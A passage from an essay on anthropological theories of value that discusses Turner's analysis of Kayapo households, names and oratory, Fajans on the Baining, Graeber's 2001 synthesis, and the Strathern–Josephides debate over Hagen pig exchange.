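Marx wrote little about societies where nobody sells labour. The Marxist anthropologists who studied them usually asked how people produced food and who ended up with it. Turner asked what people there put most of their effort into. He argued that in societies without a state, people spend less time growing food than bringing up children and preparing one another for new positions in life. This preparation goes on long after childhood, because a man has to learn how to be a son-in-law and later an elder, and other people have to start treating him as one.

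Turner counted all this as production. He thought growing food was a necessary but secondary part of the larger job of making people and families. Graeber suspected that Marxists had overlooked this larger job out of simple sexism. They pictured production as burly men hammering at glowing iron, and left child care to women and the study of it to kinship specialists. By then, those specialists had collected a huge amount of evidence that Turner could use.

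Graeber gives no figures for the claim about time, and they would be hard to find because Kayapo women do most of their work with young children beside them. A mother who takes her children to the garden is growing food and bringing them up at the same time, so her hours can't be divided between the two. The claim is more convincing as a statement about what people treat as important, which is also how Graeber reads Marx.

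### The Baining: growing food and giving it

Fajans worked among the Baining, who grow taro in scattered hamlets in the mountains of New Britain, an island of Papua New Guinea. They have no chiefs, clans, age grades or initiation societies, and she called their way of life a kind of "egalitarian anarchism". Their ideas about work come close to a labour theory of value. The Baining hold that people differ from animals because people work, and they think of work as heat and sweat, above all in the garden. They regard newborn children as rather wild creatures whom adults turn into human beings by feeding them. Feeding a child makes someone a parent more than giving birth does. Fostering is so common that almost every house where people cook has at least one child to feed.

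A Baining gardener earns some credit for growing taro, but people admire giving food away more than anything else. Graeber used this example to explain two terms that Turner took from Marx. Production is the work that creates potential value, and realization is the public recognition that makes that value count. A Baining woman produces value when she digs her garden and realizes it when she feeds a child with what she has grown.

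Adults give one another food as well. Two men who meet on a path will almost always offer each other betel nut, and neighbours swap equal amounts of taro before cooking dinner. Nobody ends up with more than he had, but Fajans argued that these swaps keep Baining society going. The Baining have no clan or council that would continue without the swaps, and if people stopped dealing with one another, there would be nobody to admire a good provider.

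In a Baining hamlet, most people can see who grew the taro and who ate it, and Graeber found little exploitation or fetishism there. Among the Kayapo, the people who do the work are much further removed from the people who receive the recognition.

### The Kayapo village

The Kayapo live in the states of Pará and Mato Grosso. When Turner described their villages, they held 150 to 400 people and stood on average more than a hundred miles apart. The Kayapo garden around the village for part of the year, and for part of it they split into groups that trek through the forest to hunt and gather. The houses form a ring around an open plaza, with the men's house in the middle. Behind the ring is a strip the Kayapo call the black or dead ground, where they bury people. They say a proper village has two halves, each with a men's house, although the villages Turner knew had only one.

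A girl grows up, marries and grows old in the house where she was born, but her brother has to leave it. When he is about eight, a "substitute father", who must not be a relative, sponsors his move to the men's house. He goes through initiation at about fourteen. When his first child is born, he moves in with his wife and her parents and joins the grade of fathers, where men with many children rank above men with few. Women have grades and sponsors of their own, but they do not take a leading part in the politics of the plaza.

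The young husband enters his wife's house as its most junior adult. He should be "ashamed" in front of her parents, keeping his distance and not mentioning any desire for food or sex. His father-in-law can talk freely about his own appetites and tell the young man what to do. Turner called this quality dominance, or in 2003 "power". Graeber wrote that the Kayapo have no name for it, but Turner later listed several expressions that mean something like performing properly or putting things in their right order, and one of them forms part of the word for chief.

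Kayapo children have much easier relations with their grandparents, their mother's brothers and their father's sisters. Turner connected these relations with a second value, beauty. The word for it means that a thing is complete and well made, and the Kayapo use it to describe a song, a person's character or a ceremony that has been performed properly.

The institutions of the plaza enlarge both kinds of family relation. The age grades rank men and women as a household ranks its generations, and the great ceremonies bring the whole village together for children who are receiving names from their uncles, aunts and grandparents. These institutions also control the family relations they enlarge. The men's house takes a boy out of one family, and the grade of fathers sends him into another. The households depend on the plaza to renew themselves in the approved way, and the plaza depends on them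 for its people.

### Two turns of the household

Turner needed a standard unit of work to talk about value in Marx's sense, and he used the time a family takes to turn children into parents. Every Kayapo passes the same points, such as puberty, marriage and the birth of grandchildren. The village marks them with ceremonies and entry into a new grade, so the Kayapo set the unit themselves. Turner called the periods between these points "socially necessary production time", after Marx, and argued that a person at each stage embodies the production time spent making him or her.

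Suppose a couple has a daughter. In the household's first cycle, they raise her until she can marry and have a child. In the second, she and her husband raise children under the same roof, and the older couple become grandparents, parents-in-law and heads of a three-generation house, with a much higher rank than before. Their new rank depended on the raising of a second set of children, and their daughter and son-in-law did most of that work.

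Turner called the higher rank a surplus that the parents-in-law appropriate. They can do so because they control their daughter and the house, which the young man needs to have a family. A Kayapo father can insist that his married daughter stay at home, and the chief will support him. Turner saw chiefs refuse to let young men take their brides out of the brides' mothers' houses or to another village, and refuse couples who wanted a house of their own. In his analysis, the daughter and the house correspond to the factory in Marx, because whoever controls them can collect the benefit of others' work.

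A man with no daughters will never head such a house, yet he too rises through the grades as he ages and may become a respected speaker. Unlike Turner, Graeber concluded that the younger generation as a whole raises the status of the older one, and that the surplus goes mainly to elders as a group and only secondarily to particular in-laws. Both accounts may be true, but if Turner's mechanism matters most, a man with several sons-in-law at home should have more influence in the plaza than a man of the same age with none.

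Turner thought the whole arrangement rested on men's control of women. Kayapo women usually do work that they can interrupt to look after a child. This keeps them near home, where others can control their work more easily, and people then treat this division of work as part of what a woman is. Turner also described men using force. On some ritual occasions groups of men had sex with women chosen for the purpose, who were not always willing, and men threatened to rape women who came too close to camps where boys were in seclusion. He never heard of anyone carrying out the threat at the camps, but he believed the threat helped to keep men in power everywhere. Graeber held that inequality in societies without a state depends much less on force than a landlord's rule over his peasants does. Turner's evidence on women, and on the chiefs who kept young couples where they were, makes that contrast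 look too sharp.

### Beautiful names

Kayapo parents may not name their own children. They believe that members of one family share a physical substance, so parents can make a sick child worse by eating meat. In their view, this bond belongs to nature and cannot give a child a place in society. People told Turner that a child named by its parents would die before it was old enough for initiation. Names have to come from grandparents, mother's brothers or father's sisters.

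Under the rule, a man who had to leave his mother's house as a boy returns to give a name to his sister's child. Each marriage scatters a family further, and Turner saw the naming as a way for its former members to reunite through the next generation.

Every Kayapo child gets a name, but some receive a "beautiful" one at a ceremony for the whole village. The Kayapo call these names wild and great, and consider them too powerful for infants. In 2014 Fajans and Turner watched a ceremony in which children in beads and feathers had to stand still while dancers dressed as jaguars came at them. Relatives then honoured the children with names for their courage. The names usually come with heirloom ornaments called *nekretch*, which Graeber describes as the only physical wealth in traditional Kayapo life. The parents have to sponsor the ceremony, which is a heavy burden without many relatives to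 help.

People without such a name are "common". In his 2011 Marett lecture, *Beauty and the beast*, Turner treats the beautiful and the common as two status groups. Beautiful people tend to have more relatives to call on, better access to resources and a better chance of becoming leaders. They are generally supposed to eat only beautiful animals, and a rude expression for common people describes them as eating birds thrown on the fire with the feathers still on. It is hard to tell how many of these advantages come from the name itself. Only parents with many relatives can easily hold the ceremony, so the children who receive beautiful names would probably have had wide connections anyway.

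The Kayapo also expect people to become more beautiful with age, but even the most accomplished person can lose everything that makes him beautiful. In the state they call *aybanh*, a person picks up whatever weapon is at hand, attacks people at random, can no longer speak coherently and falls into a coma. The Kayapo explain this by saying that the hair or substance of an animal, often a jaguar, has entered the body. Leaders are also at risk. Graeber wrote in 2001 that Turner had never taken up Munn's idea of negative value. Turner came close to it in his later lecture, since a person who is *aybanh* undoes the years of work that others put into making him human.

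### Who may speak in the plaza

An elder's rank means little until other people can see it, and Kayapo elders realize it mainly by speaking or singing in front of the village. Older women keen, or wail mournfully, at public events. Senior men harangue the community about its affairs. Only chiefs may perform *ben*, the highest-ranking form, which is a kind of chanted oratory. The Kayapo word for chief refers to this right, and Turner translates it as one who performs the special chants in their proper contexts.

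Speech suits the purpose because young husbands have little freedom to use it. A man who once had to keep quiet about his hunger in his wife's house now tells several hundred people what they ought to do. He shows dominance by speaking without restraint, and beauty by speaking in a complete and polished style. The chant combines both most fully. By performing it, a chief also enables a ceremony to go ahead.

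Women do much of the work of raising children, but the form of speech open to them ranks lowest. An older woman can jointly head her household and keen in public, but she can go no further, however many people she has raised.

### Names and chants as tokens

Turner argues that a chant and a dollar bill both do the three things Marx found in money. They measure value, because people use them to tell who has more of it. They are the means of realizing value, because the audience needs something it can see or hear. And people come to want them for their own sake. A Kayapo man wants to become a person others listen to, just as a worker wants her pay, and neither usually thinks about the rest of the system. Graeber thought that here a theory of value finally connects the order of a society with what particular people desire.

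Tokens can measure in three ways:

- **Having or lacking.** A Kayapo child either has a beautiful name or does not. Nobody ranks one beautiful name above another.
- **Ranking.** A chief's chant stands above a speech, and a speech stands above keening, but no one can say by how much.
- **Proportion.** Twenty francs are exactly four times five francs. Only money, among the tokens discussed here, works like this.

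Tokens also differ in whether people can store them. A worker can save her wages and spend them next year somewhere else. A speech exists only while the speaker is speaking, so its value circulates and is realized in the same place, before the same people. Fajans distinguished exchange, in which property changes hands, from circulation, in which valued qualities pass between people. When a Kayapo elder speaks, his listeners take in his power and beauty although he has handed nothing over. An heirloom may add to its owner's standing while it stays hidden, if others know he has it.

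People fall into fetishism, with these tokens as with kula shells, because they see the token and not the work behind it. Someone who buys a futon notices that it is comfortable but does not think of the people who designed and sewed it to be comfortable. Similarly, a chief can seem to have authority because he speaks with authority. Graeber added that such beliefs are often partly true, since a fine speech does persuade people and a chant does start a ceremony. The mistake is to credit the speaker with the whole result and forget the people who brought up his audience.

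### What people know about their own actions

Marx wrote that even the worst architect has an advantage over the best bee, because the architect imagines the building before he puts it up. Turner thought that people, though they act on purpose, can explain only part of what they are doing. Marx and Engels had argued in *The German Ideology* that when people produce what they need, they also set up relations with one another, become a certain sort of person and acquire new needs. Usually they have only the thing they are making in mind.

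A Kayapo husband who brings home a tapir knows that he is feeding his wife's family. He is also maintaining a kind of household in which husbands defer, and learning to be a man who will one day expect deference himself. His hunting helps his father-in-law gain standing in the plaza, where public life takes place. He can want to hunt well without thinking about these other effects.

Turner took his explanation from Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who studied how children learn to reason. A very young child believes that a ball no longer exists once it rolls out of sight. An older child who has a brother called Robert may be slow to realize that Robert has a brother too. Children grow out of such mistakes by learning to allow for other points of view. Adults do this without effort when they look at the front of a house and assume it has a back. They do it less well with a family or a village,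 because they would have to keep in mind how it looks to everyone in it. So they mistake their own view for the whole, and whatever they have helped to make without noticing seems to come from outside.

The best Kayapo evidence for this concerns ceremonies. The Kayapo say that human beings cannot invent songs or ceremonies and that they originally got them from animals, birds, fish or ghosts. Yet they recreate their society through these ceremonies. Turner argued that because the Kayapo do not think they can change the basic form of their society, they do not think they made it.

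Turner found the same idea in a myth he studied for forty-five years. At the start of the myth, people have no fire and warm scraps of meat in the sun. A man takes his wife's young brother into the forest to catch macaws and leaves him stranded in a nest on a cliff. A jaguar rescues the boy, brings him home and feeds him roast meat. The jaguar's wife threatens the boy until he shoots her with a bow the jaguar has made for him, and he returns to his village with an ember. The men then turn into animals, fetch the burning log from the jaguar's house and share it among the women of every household. Turner pointed out that the boy leaves home, grows up elsewhere and returns as a man, much as every Kayapo boy does, and that the village acquires fire through the same journey. He concluded that in the myth people make their society and themselves through the same process.

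That is Turner's interpretation, and the Kayapo who tell the story to their children at bedtime might not put it this way. An origin story is also uncertain evidence of what people understand. Turner noted that at American weddings people speak of God as the author of marriage, while accepting that the bride and groom are responsible for their own. A wife who agrees may still know how much work it takes to stay married. The Kayapo can also take a wider view when they need to. From 1990, with Turner's help, they made films to document their way of life and defend it against miners, loggers, ranchers and dam builders, so they must know that it depends partly on what they do.

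Graeber tried to ground the limit on self-knowledge in logic. The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel had proved that a consistent system of mathematics above a certain strength cannot prove its own consistency. Piaget took this to mean that one can always build a higher level of knowledge, and Graeber inferred that people always act at a level one step above the level they can explain. The inference is weak, because Gödel's theorem is about formal proofs, not about how well a skilled orator can describe what he does. Turner's evidence supports a more modest claim. If Kluckhohn's interviewers had asked people in a Kayapo village what they wanted, they would probably have heard about names, ceremonies and the right to be listened to. The answers would have been sincere, but the interviewers would still have had to watch the households to find out why anyone wanted those things.

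### A surplus without hours

Turner took the word "surplus" from a theory in which it can be calculated by subtracting wages from output. A Kayapo village has no wages or measured working hours, so it is unclear whether the word still means anything there.

Graeber is inconsistent about how many turns of the household it takes to produce an adult or an elder. In his main text, one turn produces a marriageable adult and a second produces an elder. In a note, he says that young adults are the product of two turns and elders of three. An elder would then embody either twice as much work as a young adult or one and a half times as much. That difference would matter in a factory's accounts, but probably nothing in Kayapo life depends on it. The Kayapo need to know who is senior to whom, and elders rank above young adults on either count.

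The turns also vary in size. A couple with six children does more work in one turn than a couple with one child, and the Kayapo recognise this by ranking fathers of many children above fathers of few. But this too is only a ranking. Graeber conceded in another note that "creative energies" cannot be quantified and that no society has a fixed sum of them. Without a total there can be no shares, so Turner's statement that persons embody different proportions of their society's productive time cannot be literally true. He can still say that more work lies behind an elder than behind a youth, which keeps Marx's link between value and labour without measuring the labour.

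Even without calculating amounts, one can ask whether the elders take anything from the young. A worker has less when his employer keeps part of what he produces, but a son-in-law does not have less rank because his father-in-law has more, since he is not yet old enough for it anyway. He does give up the freedom to live where he likes and speak as he likes. Some young men plainly minded, since the chiefs had to refuse them. If the young couples left, the elders would no longer head three-generation households.

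The British anthropologist Peter Rivière offered a simpler explanation for societies of this region. He thought older people controlled the young to get their labour, which provided food and services. Turner replied that the societies of central Brazil produce no surplus of food, and that "a few extra scraps" would be a poor reason to organise a whole life. Turner's explanation fits the prestige of oratory better. Rivière's could still account for some behaviour inside a house, where a son-in-law who hunts well must be useful to his wife's parents whatever his effect on their rank.

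The more serious difficulty is that most juniors who live long enough become elders themselves. Turner called this a revolving hierarchy and accepted that it differs from a class system, where workers do not normally become owners. Over a lifetime it resembles a pension scheme, in which each generation supports the one before and expects the same from the one after. A man who defers to his in-laws for twenty years and then receives deference for twenty can object to how he was treated in the early years, but perhaps not to the arrangement over his whole adult life.

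The argument for exploitation is stronger where not everyone gets a turn at the top of the hierarchy. A man who dies young never gets back what he put in. A woman may raise children all her life and still have no right to make a speech in the plaza. A child whose parents could not provide a ceremony grows up common, and may have to watch people with beautiful names become leaders although he has worked as hard as they have. Turner suspected that systems of this kind were the forerunners of the class societies of the Andes, but the Kayapo evidence cannot settle this. Fieldworkers can check the more limited claim that elders owe their standing to younger people who are not free to leave. If young couples in some villages began to live where they pleased, and the old men there still spoke in the plaza with the same authority, that would count against Turner's account of where the authority comes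 from.

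## David Graeber's synthesis: one account of economic, social and linguistic value (2001)

Munn developed her theory on one small island, and Turner his in the villages of one Amazonian people. Graeber, who did his fieldwork in the highlands of Madagascar, wanted an account that would also cover a factory worker's wages and the English crown jewels. In *Toward an Anthropological Theory of Value*, he proposed that people are ultimately evaluating actions, whatever they seem to be evaluating. He defined value as the way people's own actions become meaningful to them by becoming part of a larger social whole.

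Suppose a woman sews a quilt. On her bed, it would be a warm cover, but she enters it at the county fair, where the judges hang it beside the other quilts and give her the ribbon for second place. The ribbon is a token of value. She can see from it how her months of sewing compare with other people's, and next year she may sew in order to win first prize. The larger whole here is the fair, with its rules, its judges and the other quilters. A Gawan's gifts of food become part of the kula ring in much the same way, and a worker's week becomes part of the market.

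The whole does not have to exist in the form people imagine. According to Graeber, no Kayapo village has had both of its proper halves since 1936, because rivalries between leaders split them all. He reports that sixty years later people still described a village as having two halves and sometimes talked of reuniting. A Kayapo leader can therefore act for the sake of a complete village that he has never seen. An observer who only maps the houses will miss this imagined village, and has to ask people what they think they belong to.

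Graeber thought earlier theorists had gone wrong by looking for value in things that stay still. Economists treat prestige as a kind of good, and Saussure held that linguists must study a language as if it existed outside time. Graeber traced this habit to the victory of the Greek philosopher Parmenides, who thought change was an illusion, over Heraclitus, who thought apparently fixed things were really patterns of change. A river lasts as a pattern of flow, although its water is always different. Graeber saw families, offices and markets in the same way, as patterns of action that last only while people keep acting. The county fair will still be there next year if people organise it and quilters enter it, so the woman who sews for the ribbon also helps to keep up the fair that makes the ribbon worth having.

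### A share of a society's effort

In this theory, a thing's economic value is the share of a society's creative effort that goes into it. The pie chart that Graeber used to explain Marx gives 19 percent of the American economy to health care, 16 percent to cars, 7 percent to television and Hollywood, and 0.2 percent to the fine arts. These figures are illustrative, not real statistics. When he replaces dollars with labour, he gives cars 7 percent of the total and a single car 0.000000000007 percent. Taken literally, this would mean that Americans build a trillion cars a year, but he meant only that a single car's share is very small.

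Marx could estimate the shares of labour because employers buy labour by the hour. Graeber wanted to include unpaid work, so he counted every investment of "human time and energy, intelligence, concern". He conceded that even an outside analyst can make only an extremely rough estimate of this, and that the people concerned will have forgotten most of the effort or never known of it.

Annette Weiner, an American anthropologist who worked in the Trobriands, had argued that some treasures, such as crown jewels, have an absolute value that no exchange could match, and that their owners' fear of losing them measures this value. Graeber suggested that such treasures owe their value to all the work people have done to guard and preserve them. The guards would say instead that they protect the jewels because the jewels are precious. Both can be true over a long enough period, since each generation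 guards the jewels partly because earlier generations took so much trouble over them, and so gives the next generation another reason to guard them.

A household object can gain value in a similar way. In an influential 1986 essay on commodities, the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai followed the German sociologist Georg Simmel in defining a thing's value by what somebody would give up to get it. Graeber tested this definition on a rocking chair that a shop sells, a family keeps for years as an heirloom, and somebody then sells again. He argued that by Simmel's definition, the chair's sentimental value to the family is no value at all. If value comes from actions, the years in the family count, because people rocked their babies in the chair and mended it when it broke. The chair matters to their grandchildren for that reason, whether or not a buyer would pay extra.

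But the effort a society puts into something often doesn't match its importance, much as price and usefulness differ in Smith's puzzle about water and diamonds. A city may need only a few hundred people to run its water supply and several thousand to make and sell jewellery, but nobody would conclude that the city cares more about jewellery. Health care may take a large share of a country's labour because doctors have a great deal of paperwork. And no one decides on the shares, which are the sum of what millions of people do for their own reasons. A defender of Graeber can say that the pie chart shows what a society treats as important in practice, whatever its members need or say they want. That is worth knowing, but it is narrower than importance in the ordinary sense.

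### Value for wages, values for everything else

A restaurant cook's work has a value, which is roughly her wage. If she makes the same dish at home for her children, people are more likely to speak of her values. Graeber attributed this change from singular to plural to the market in labour. An employer can compare an hour of cooking with an hour of plumbing because he pays for both in money. Nobody pays wages for housework, hobbies or political campaigning, and Graeber thought it was probably no coincidence that these are the areas of life where people talk about family values, religious virtues or the aesthetic values of art. Without money as a common measure, these values remain separate, and no one can say how much honour equals a given amount of family love.

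Graeber discusses the Mae-Enga of highland New Guinea, drawing on the economic anthropologist Christopher Gregory. The Mae-Enga sort the objects they exchange into six ranks. Live pigs and cassowaries (large flightless birds) are at the top, and people exchange them only for one another. Pearl-shell pendants, feather headdresses and stone axes come next, and everyday food comes last. Everyone knows that a pig ranks above an axe, but since nobody exchanges axes for pigs, nobody can say how many axes a pig is worth. Gregory concluded that economists' talk of value does not apply here and that one should speak only of rank. Graeber kept the word "value" because, in his theory, people can measure actions by ranking alone.

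In the 2005 preface to his reissued chapter, Graeber extended the argument from measurement to motives. He argued that once people set aside one area of life where everybody is supposed to calculate and get as much as possible, they come to see the rest as the place for ideals and unselfishness. He noted that markets and the world religions, which teach pure altruism, tend to appear at the same time. Christian missionaries in places with little trade still teach both ways of acting, wanting converts to save and invest during the working week and to give selflessly in church. In societies organised around gifts, according to Graeber, the two motives are much harder to separate. A man may put himself permanently at the service of the family that gave him a wife, or shower wealth on a rival to make him feel small, and neither act is simply selfish or generous.

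The market also keeps people at home and people in workplaces from seeing each other's work. A family that buys a futon does not see who made it, and an employer who hires a joiner does not see who raised him and taught him to hold a chisel, so his skill looks like something for sale on its own. Graeber called the market "a vast force of social amnesia". This applies Turner's argument about the making of people to an economy where goods are no longer made at home.

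Graeber's explanation works well for the fact that there are many values and no exchange rate between them. It works less well for what Kluckhohn thought was their main feature, that they concern what people ought to want. Suppose a collector offers a widow £5,000 for her husband's letters. She can now compare them with her rent and groceries in the same unit, but she may still refuse because she thinks it would be wrong to sell. The line between paid and unpaid work is also less clear than the argument suggests, since many nurses and teachers have strong ideals about their paid work. Graeber allowed for this a little when he wrote that homes, churches and museums are only "relatively insulated" from the market.

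### Meaning by contrast

Linguistic value depends on comparison; for Saussure, "red" means what it does because of the other colour words. Graeber paired this with an older idea from biblical scholarship, that a text means what its author intended. He found both ideas in Marx's account of money. A worker's pay has meaning for her because it sums up what she set out to do all week. But earning £600 means very little to her until she knows that other people earn £400 or £900. Her intentions become a definite quantity only through comparison with everyone else's in the market.

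Graeber took the general form of this argument from Hegel. The wheels of a watch each turn at their own speed, and their movement tells the time only because the watch coordinates them. If an official uses the watch to time a race, its movement becomes part of a larger whole, and the analysis can keep widening in this way because no whole is final.

This partly repairs the fault Graeber found in structuralism. No colour word is better than another, but people work to get ribbons and wages, so they care how one ribbon or wage differs from another. The difference between first and second prize still does not by itself explain why the quilter prefers first. She prefers it because the judges give it to the better quilt, and to know why one quilt is better than another she has to know what quilters admire. So the linguistic sense of value depends on ideals, which the pie chart leaves out.

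The three senses of value fit together at the county fair, where one ribbon sums up a year's work, differs from the other ribbons and goes to the kind of work that quilters think worth doing. Kayapo chanting combines them in the same way. Elsewhere the connection is looser. Effort and contrast go together easily, since a share of a total is a comparison between one part and the others. But effort and ideals can conflict. A man who works sixty hours a week at the office and sees his children on Sundays may sincerely say that his family matters most to him. Graeber could answer that the man works for his family's sake, so the office hours belong to family life. This will be true of some men and not of others, and counting hours can't show which.

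Graeber defines value in two ways that he never fully reconciles, offering each as a "first approximation". In one passage, value is the proportion of a society's creative energy that goes into a thing, which an observer could estimate even if nobody in the society had ever thought about it. In the other, it is the meaning an action has for the person who performs it, which requires that person to have some view of the matter. Marx could move from one definition to the other because a wage both measures labour and is what the worker wants. Graeber joins the economic, social and linguistic senses of value wherever people have a token that both measures their labour and is what they want, as the Kayapo and the quilters do. For a parent's unpaid work, which has no such token, he shows only that the three senses are related.

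### Giving, displaying and hiding

If value belongs to actions, it can pass between people without any object changing hands. Graeber explained this through Fajans's distinction between exchange and circulation. The two usually coincide in a commercial market, because a buyer gets the thing and its value together, but elsewhere they often don't. Fajans pointed out that people in one place may realize the value of an heirloom shell only by giving it away, while people in another display it at a ceremony, and people in a third hide it and make sure others know. An anthropologist who records only gifts and sales will miss the second and third shells. Rumours, knowledge and reputations also circulate, mostly unrecorded in anyone's accounts.

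In his fourth chapter Graeber also asked why so many peoples have made their money out of things whose main use is to be looked at, such as beads, cowrie shells, gold and silver. Tiny copper axes have served as money in some places, but axes that could cut down a tree never have. The choice is puzzling because people treat money and heirloom jewellery so differently. The value of a famous kula shell depends on its name and its history of owners, while any dollar bill is as good as any other, whoever had it last. Owners tend to display such shells and heirlooms and to keep money out of sight.

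Graeber connected this difference with two ways of having power. People can act on others directly, or they can present themselves in a way that leads others to treat them as they wish. A king who covers himself in gold influences people through how he presents himself. His splendour shows how others have already treated him, and it invites his subjects to do the same by giving him more gold. Hoarded money is a power to act directly. It represents what its owner might still do, because while it stays hidden it could become anything money can buy. Marx had been struck by one example, a report that merchants in seventeenth-century Delhi buried their money, believing it would serve them after death.

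The best evidence for the contrast comes from Imerina, the kingdom in the Madagascan highlands, in the nineteenth century. Someone who hoped for wealth might wear beads or a silver chain as a *sorona*, an object that stood for the favour he was asking of the invisible powers. By wearing it he showed them how he wished to be treated, as the king did with his subjects. If he got what he had asked for, the beads could become an *ody*, a charm with power of its own, which people kept wrapped in silk and out of view. Charms acted on other people. A soldier's rifle charm, for example, made his enemies miss rather than making him bulletproof. The same beads could therefore pass from display to concealment, and from persuading others to acting on them. The missionary writer William Ellis, whose account Graeber used, described beads turning into charms but did not mention that their owners then hid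 them. Graeber inferred this from what people did with other charms.

He also admitted that few objects always fall on one side of the contrast. This makes the contrast hard to refute, since a man who waves banknotes about or locks up an heirloom can count as an exception. Fajans's hidden shell suggests a better distinction. Buried gold keeps its power even if no one else knows it is there, because the owner can dig it up and spend it among strangers. A hidden shell adds to its owner's standing only while other people know he has it, so hiding it is a form of display. Gold also depends on other people, since they must be willing to accept it.

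### The pigs of Mount Hagen

The hardest test of the theory is a case in which one person does most of the work and another gets the recognition. In *Property, Substance and Effect* (1999), the British anthropologist Marilyn Strathern recalls the first ceremonial exchange she saw at Mount Hagen, in the highlands of Papua New Guinea, in the mid-1960s. The sight of men hurrying along with heavy, mounted pearl shells dazzled her. The local people, the Melpa, call such an event a *moka*. Clans gather to give one another food, shells and above all live pigs, and the men who give the pigs win what the Melpa call a name.

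Both sides agree on most of the facts. A husband and wife raise pigs together, but she does more of the work, and only he can give them away in public. Strathern wrote in a 1972 study (quoted in Eric Hirsch's introduction to the 2022 reprint of her essays) that a man gains little prestige even from his own gardening, because anyone can make a garden. "Renown comes from being able to influence people," she explained. She described Hagen women at that time as producers and men as transactors.

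The argument began with Lisette Josephides, an anthropologist who mainly studied another highland people, the Kewa. She pointed out that a public ceremony directs attention towards some people and away from others. Anthropologists who watch two important men exchanging pigs may not ask who fed the pigs. The ceremony makes the pigs' value seem to come from the men's generosity, and hides the labour of the women who raised them. In her view this is a kind of fetishism, much like supposing that goods are valuable because customers are willing to buy them.

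Strathern replied in *The Gender of the Gift* (1988) that Josephides's argument depends on an idea of property that Hagen people do not share, though she did not deny that Hagen men dominate women. We can say that a woman loses something when her husband gives away a pig she has raised only if we assume that whoever makes a thing has a claim to it. Europeans and Americans easily assume this because they think each person owns herself and therefore her work. In a passage that Graeber quotes, Strathern asked whether the right to decide what a product is worth must "belong naturally to the producer". She granted that an outsider might use such a standard to call Hagen society unjust, but she denied that moka could conceal from Hagen women a right they had never believed in.

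Her alternative starts from relations. In Hirsch's summary, Strathern holds that Europeans and Americans take individuals for granted and see relations as something people have to build, while Melanesians take relations for granted and have to work at separating one person from another. She offers this as a descriptive contrast, and she knows that "gift" and "commodity" are her own society's terms. For example, on her reading, a Hagen dancer's feathers, shells and face paint are parts of the people who helped him, and he wears them to show the audience the support he has had. He also shows that he could step away from those people to perform.

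A pig likewise has several sources. According to Strathern, a wife feeds it to show her commitment to her marriage, and while it stays at home it embodies that marriage. When another man persuades the husband to part with it, the pig comes to embody the relation between the two men and shows the recipient's ability to create such relations. The pig was never one person's product, so nobody has stolen it from the wife. For Strathern, value always depends on how someone else sees a person or thing. One person sees a man as a representative of his clan, another as her sister's husband, and another as the owner of a pig. Bringing out one of these possibilities gives it value.

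Graeber admired Strathern's work and defended her against the charge that she had portrayed all Melanesians as thinking alike. But he thought her idea of value had the same weakness as Saussure's. She wrote that people in Melanesia compare a thing with its source. Women bartering fish in a New Guinea market, for example, will regard two similar lots as different because they came from different people. This explains why the women see the lots as different, but not why a woman wants one more than the other. To explain that, one would have to know how people compare the lots' origins. Graeber admitted that a theory of this is extremely hard to make, since every history is unique. His own account of heirlooms has the same difficulty.

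Strathern had a strong counterexample to the claim that Hagen women are exploited. If women are exploited because men control the pigs that women helped to raise, then men are exploited too, because women control the crops that men helped to grow. Graeber answered that this follows only if one compares objects one at a time. When a Hagen woman feeds pigs, she is also helping to maintain a society in which families raise pigs at home, men exchange them in public, and the gift of a pig is the best way to make a man's name. Women's work therefore does much to create a public world of men from which women are largely excluded. No one makes a name with crops in this way, so the two cases are not equal.

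I think this answers the objection about property. Graeber's complaint requires only that a woman's work supports a form of recognition that she cannot seek for herself. She need not own the pig, and nobody in Hagen need believe that she does. People can also be exploited without thinking so, just as a worker may be underpaid without knowing what others earn. But then there must be something she would object to if she knew it, and here Strathern's doubt still applies. If Hagen women cared little for the kind of name that men win at a moka, and had other ways to win the respect they wanted, their exclusion harmed them less than Graeber supposed. A defender of Strathern need not claim, as Graeber thought, that no Melanesian could imagine choosing freely whom to work for, since a woman might be able to imagine it and still prefer to raise pigs with her husband. Settling the matter would take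 evidence of what the women themselves say and do, which neither side's general argument about Melanesian ideas provides.

The remaining disagreement is over whether recognition creates value. Strathern holds that making a relation visible is what gives it value, whereas Graeber holds that recognition acknowledges something that "was, in a sense, already there". People can overlook value, or credit it to the wrong person, only if it exists before anyone recognises it. Graeber's claim that a moka misrepresents who made the pigs valuable depends on this.

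It is harder to say what existed before the moka. The wife's work certainly did, as did the fat pig and the marriage that her work had kept going. But the work did not yet have its full importance, at least by Graeber's own definition, because an action takes on meaning by becoming part of a larger whole, which here is the moka. He therefore called the earlier value a potential, an idea he took from Munn and from Turner's distinction between production and realization. Strathern's view is closer to this than he allowed, because she thinks the possibilities that other people bring out in a person result from earlier relations. They differ over what the potential consists of. Graeber traced it to a general human capacity to act and create, which the woman has whoever she is married to, while for Strathern it lies in the marriage. When a husband gives away the pig and nobody mentions his wife,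 Graeber would say that the guests have failed to see what she did, while Strathern would say that they are looking at a relation between men and that the marriage will come into view on some other occasion.

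## Society as an audience, and politics as a contest over what counts (2005 to 2013)

When two men exchange pigs at a moka, the guests' view of the exchange settles whose name grows. In 2001 Graeber had said that actions become valuable as part of a larger whole, but he had said less about the people who recognise that value. He discussed them in the political preface he wrote for his reissued chapter in 2005, and more fully in *It is value that brings universes into being*. There, Graeber (2013) argued that people can realize value only in other people's eyes, so there must always be an audience.

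A woman who wants to be a good cook cares whether she cooks better than other people. She also has a view, perhaps unspoken, about whose judgment matters. She may care a great deal about her sisters' opinion and never wonder what a restaurant critic would think. Graeber concluded that for people who pursue a form of value, "society" is simply the audience whose assessment they take seriously.

Society in this sense is an audience, not the population a census counts. A concert violinist's audience includes teachers and rival players in countries she has never visited, but not a neighbour who complains about the noise. She will never see all of them in one place, so she has to imagine them. Graeber thought that society becomes visible mainly on ritual occasions, in which he included graduations, funerals, sports matches and trade summits. Yet people imagine it as a complete universe.

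Graeber had criticised the Formalists because they could always find something for a giver to maximize. A critic can make the same objection to him, since anyone who seems to act without an audience may have an imaginary one, such as God, a dead father or posterity. As with the Formalists' better models, the answer is to name the audience first and then look for its effects. If a painter works for the approval of other painters, her work should change when their taste does, and she should care little about praise from tourists.

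### A village with a missing half

The Kayapo still described a proper village as one with two halves long after the last such village had split, and Graeber asked why they all insisted on an arrangement that no longer existed.

The halves matter little from day to day, but they matter in the great naming ceremonies, where sponsors from one half should give names and heirlooms to children from the other. The Kayapo say these ceremonies are above ordinary power struggles. But such struggles have left them without the second half, so they have to improvise an equivalent for each ceremony.

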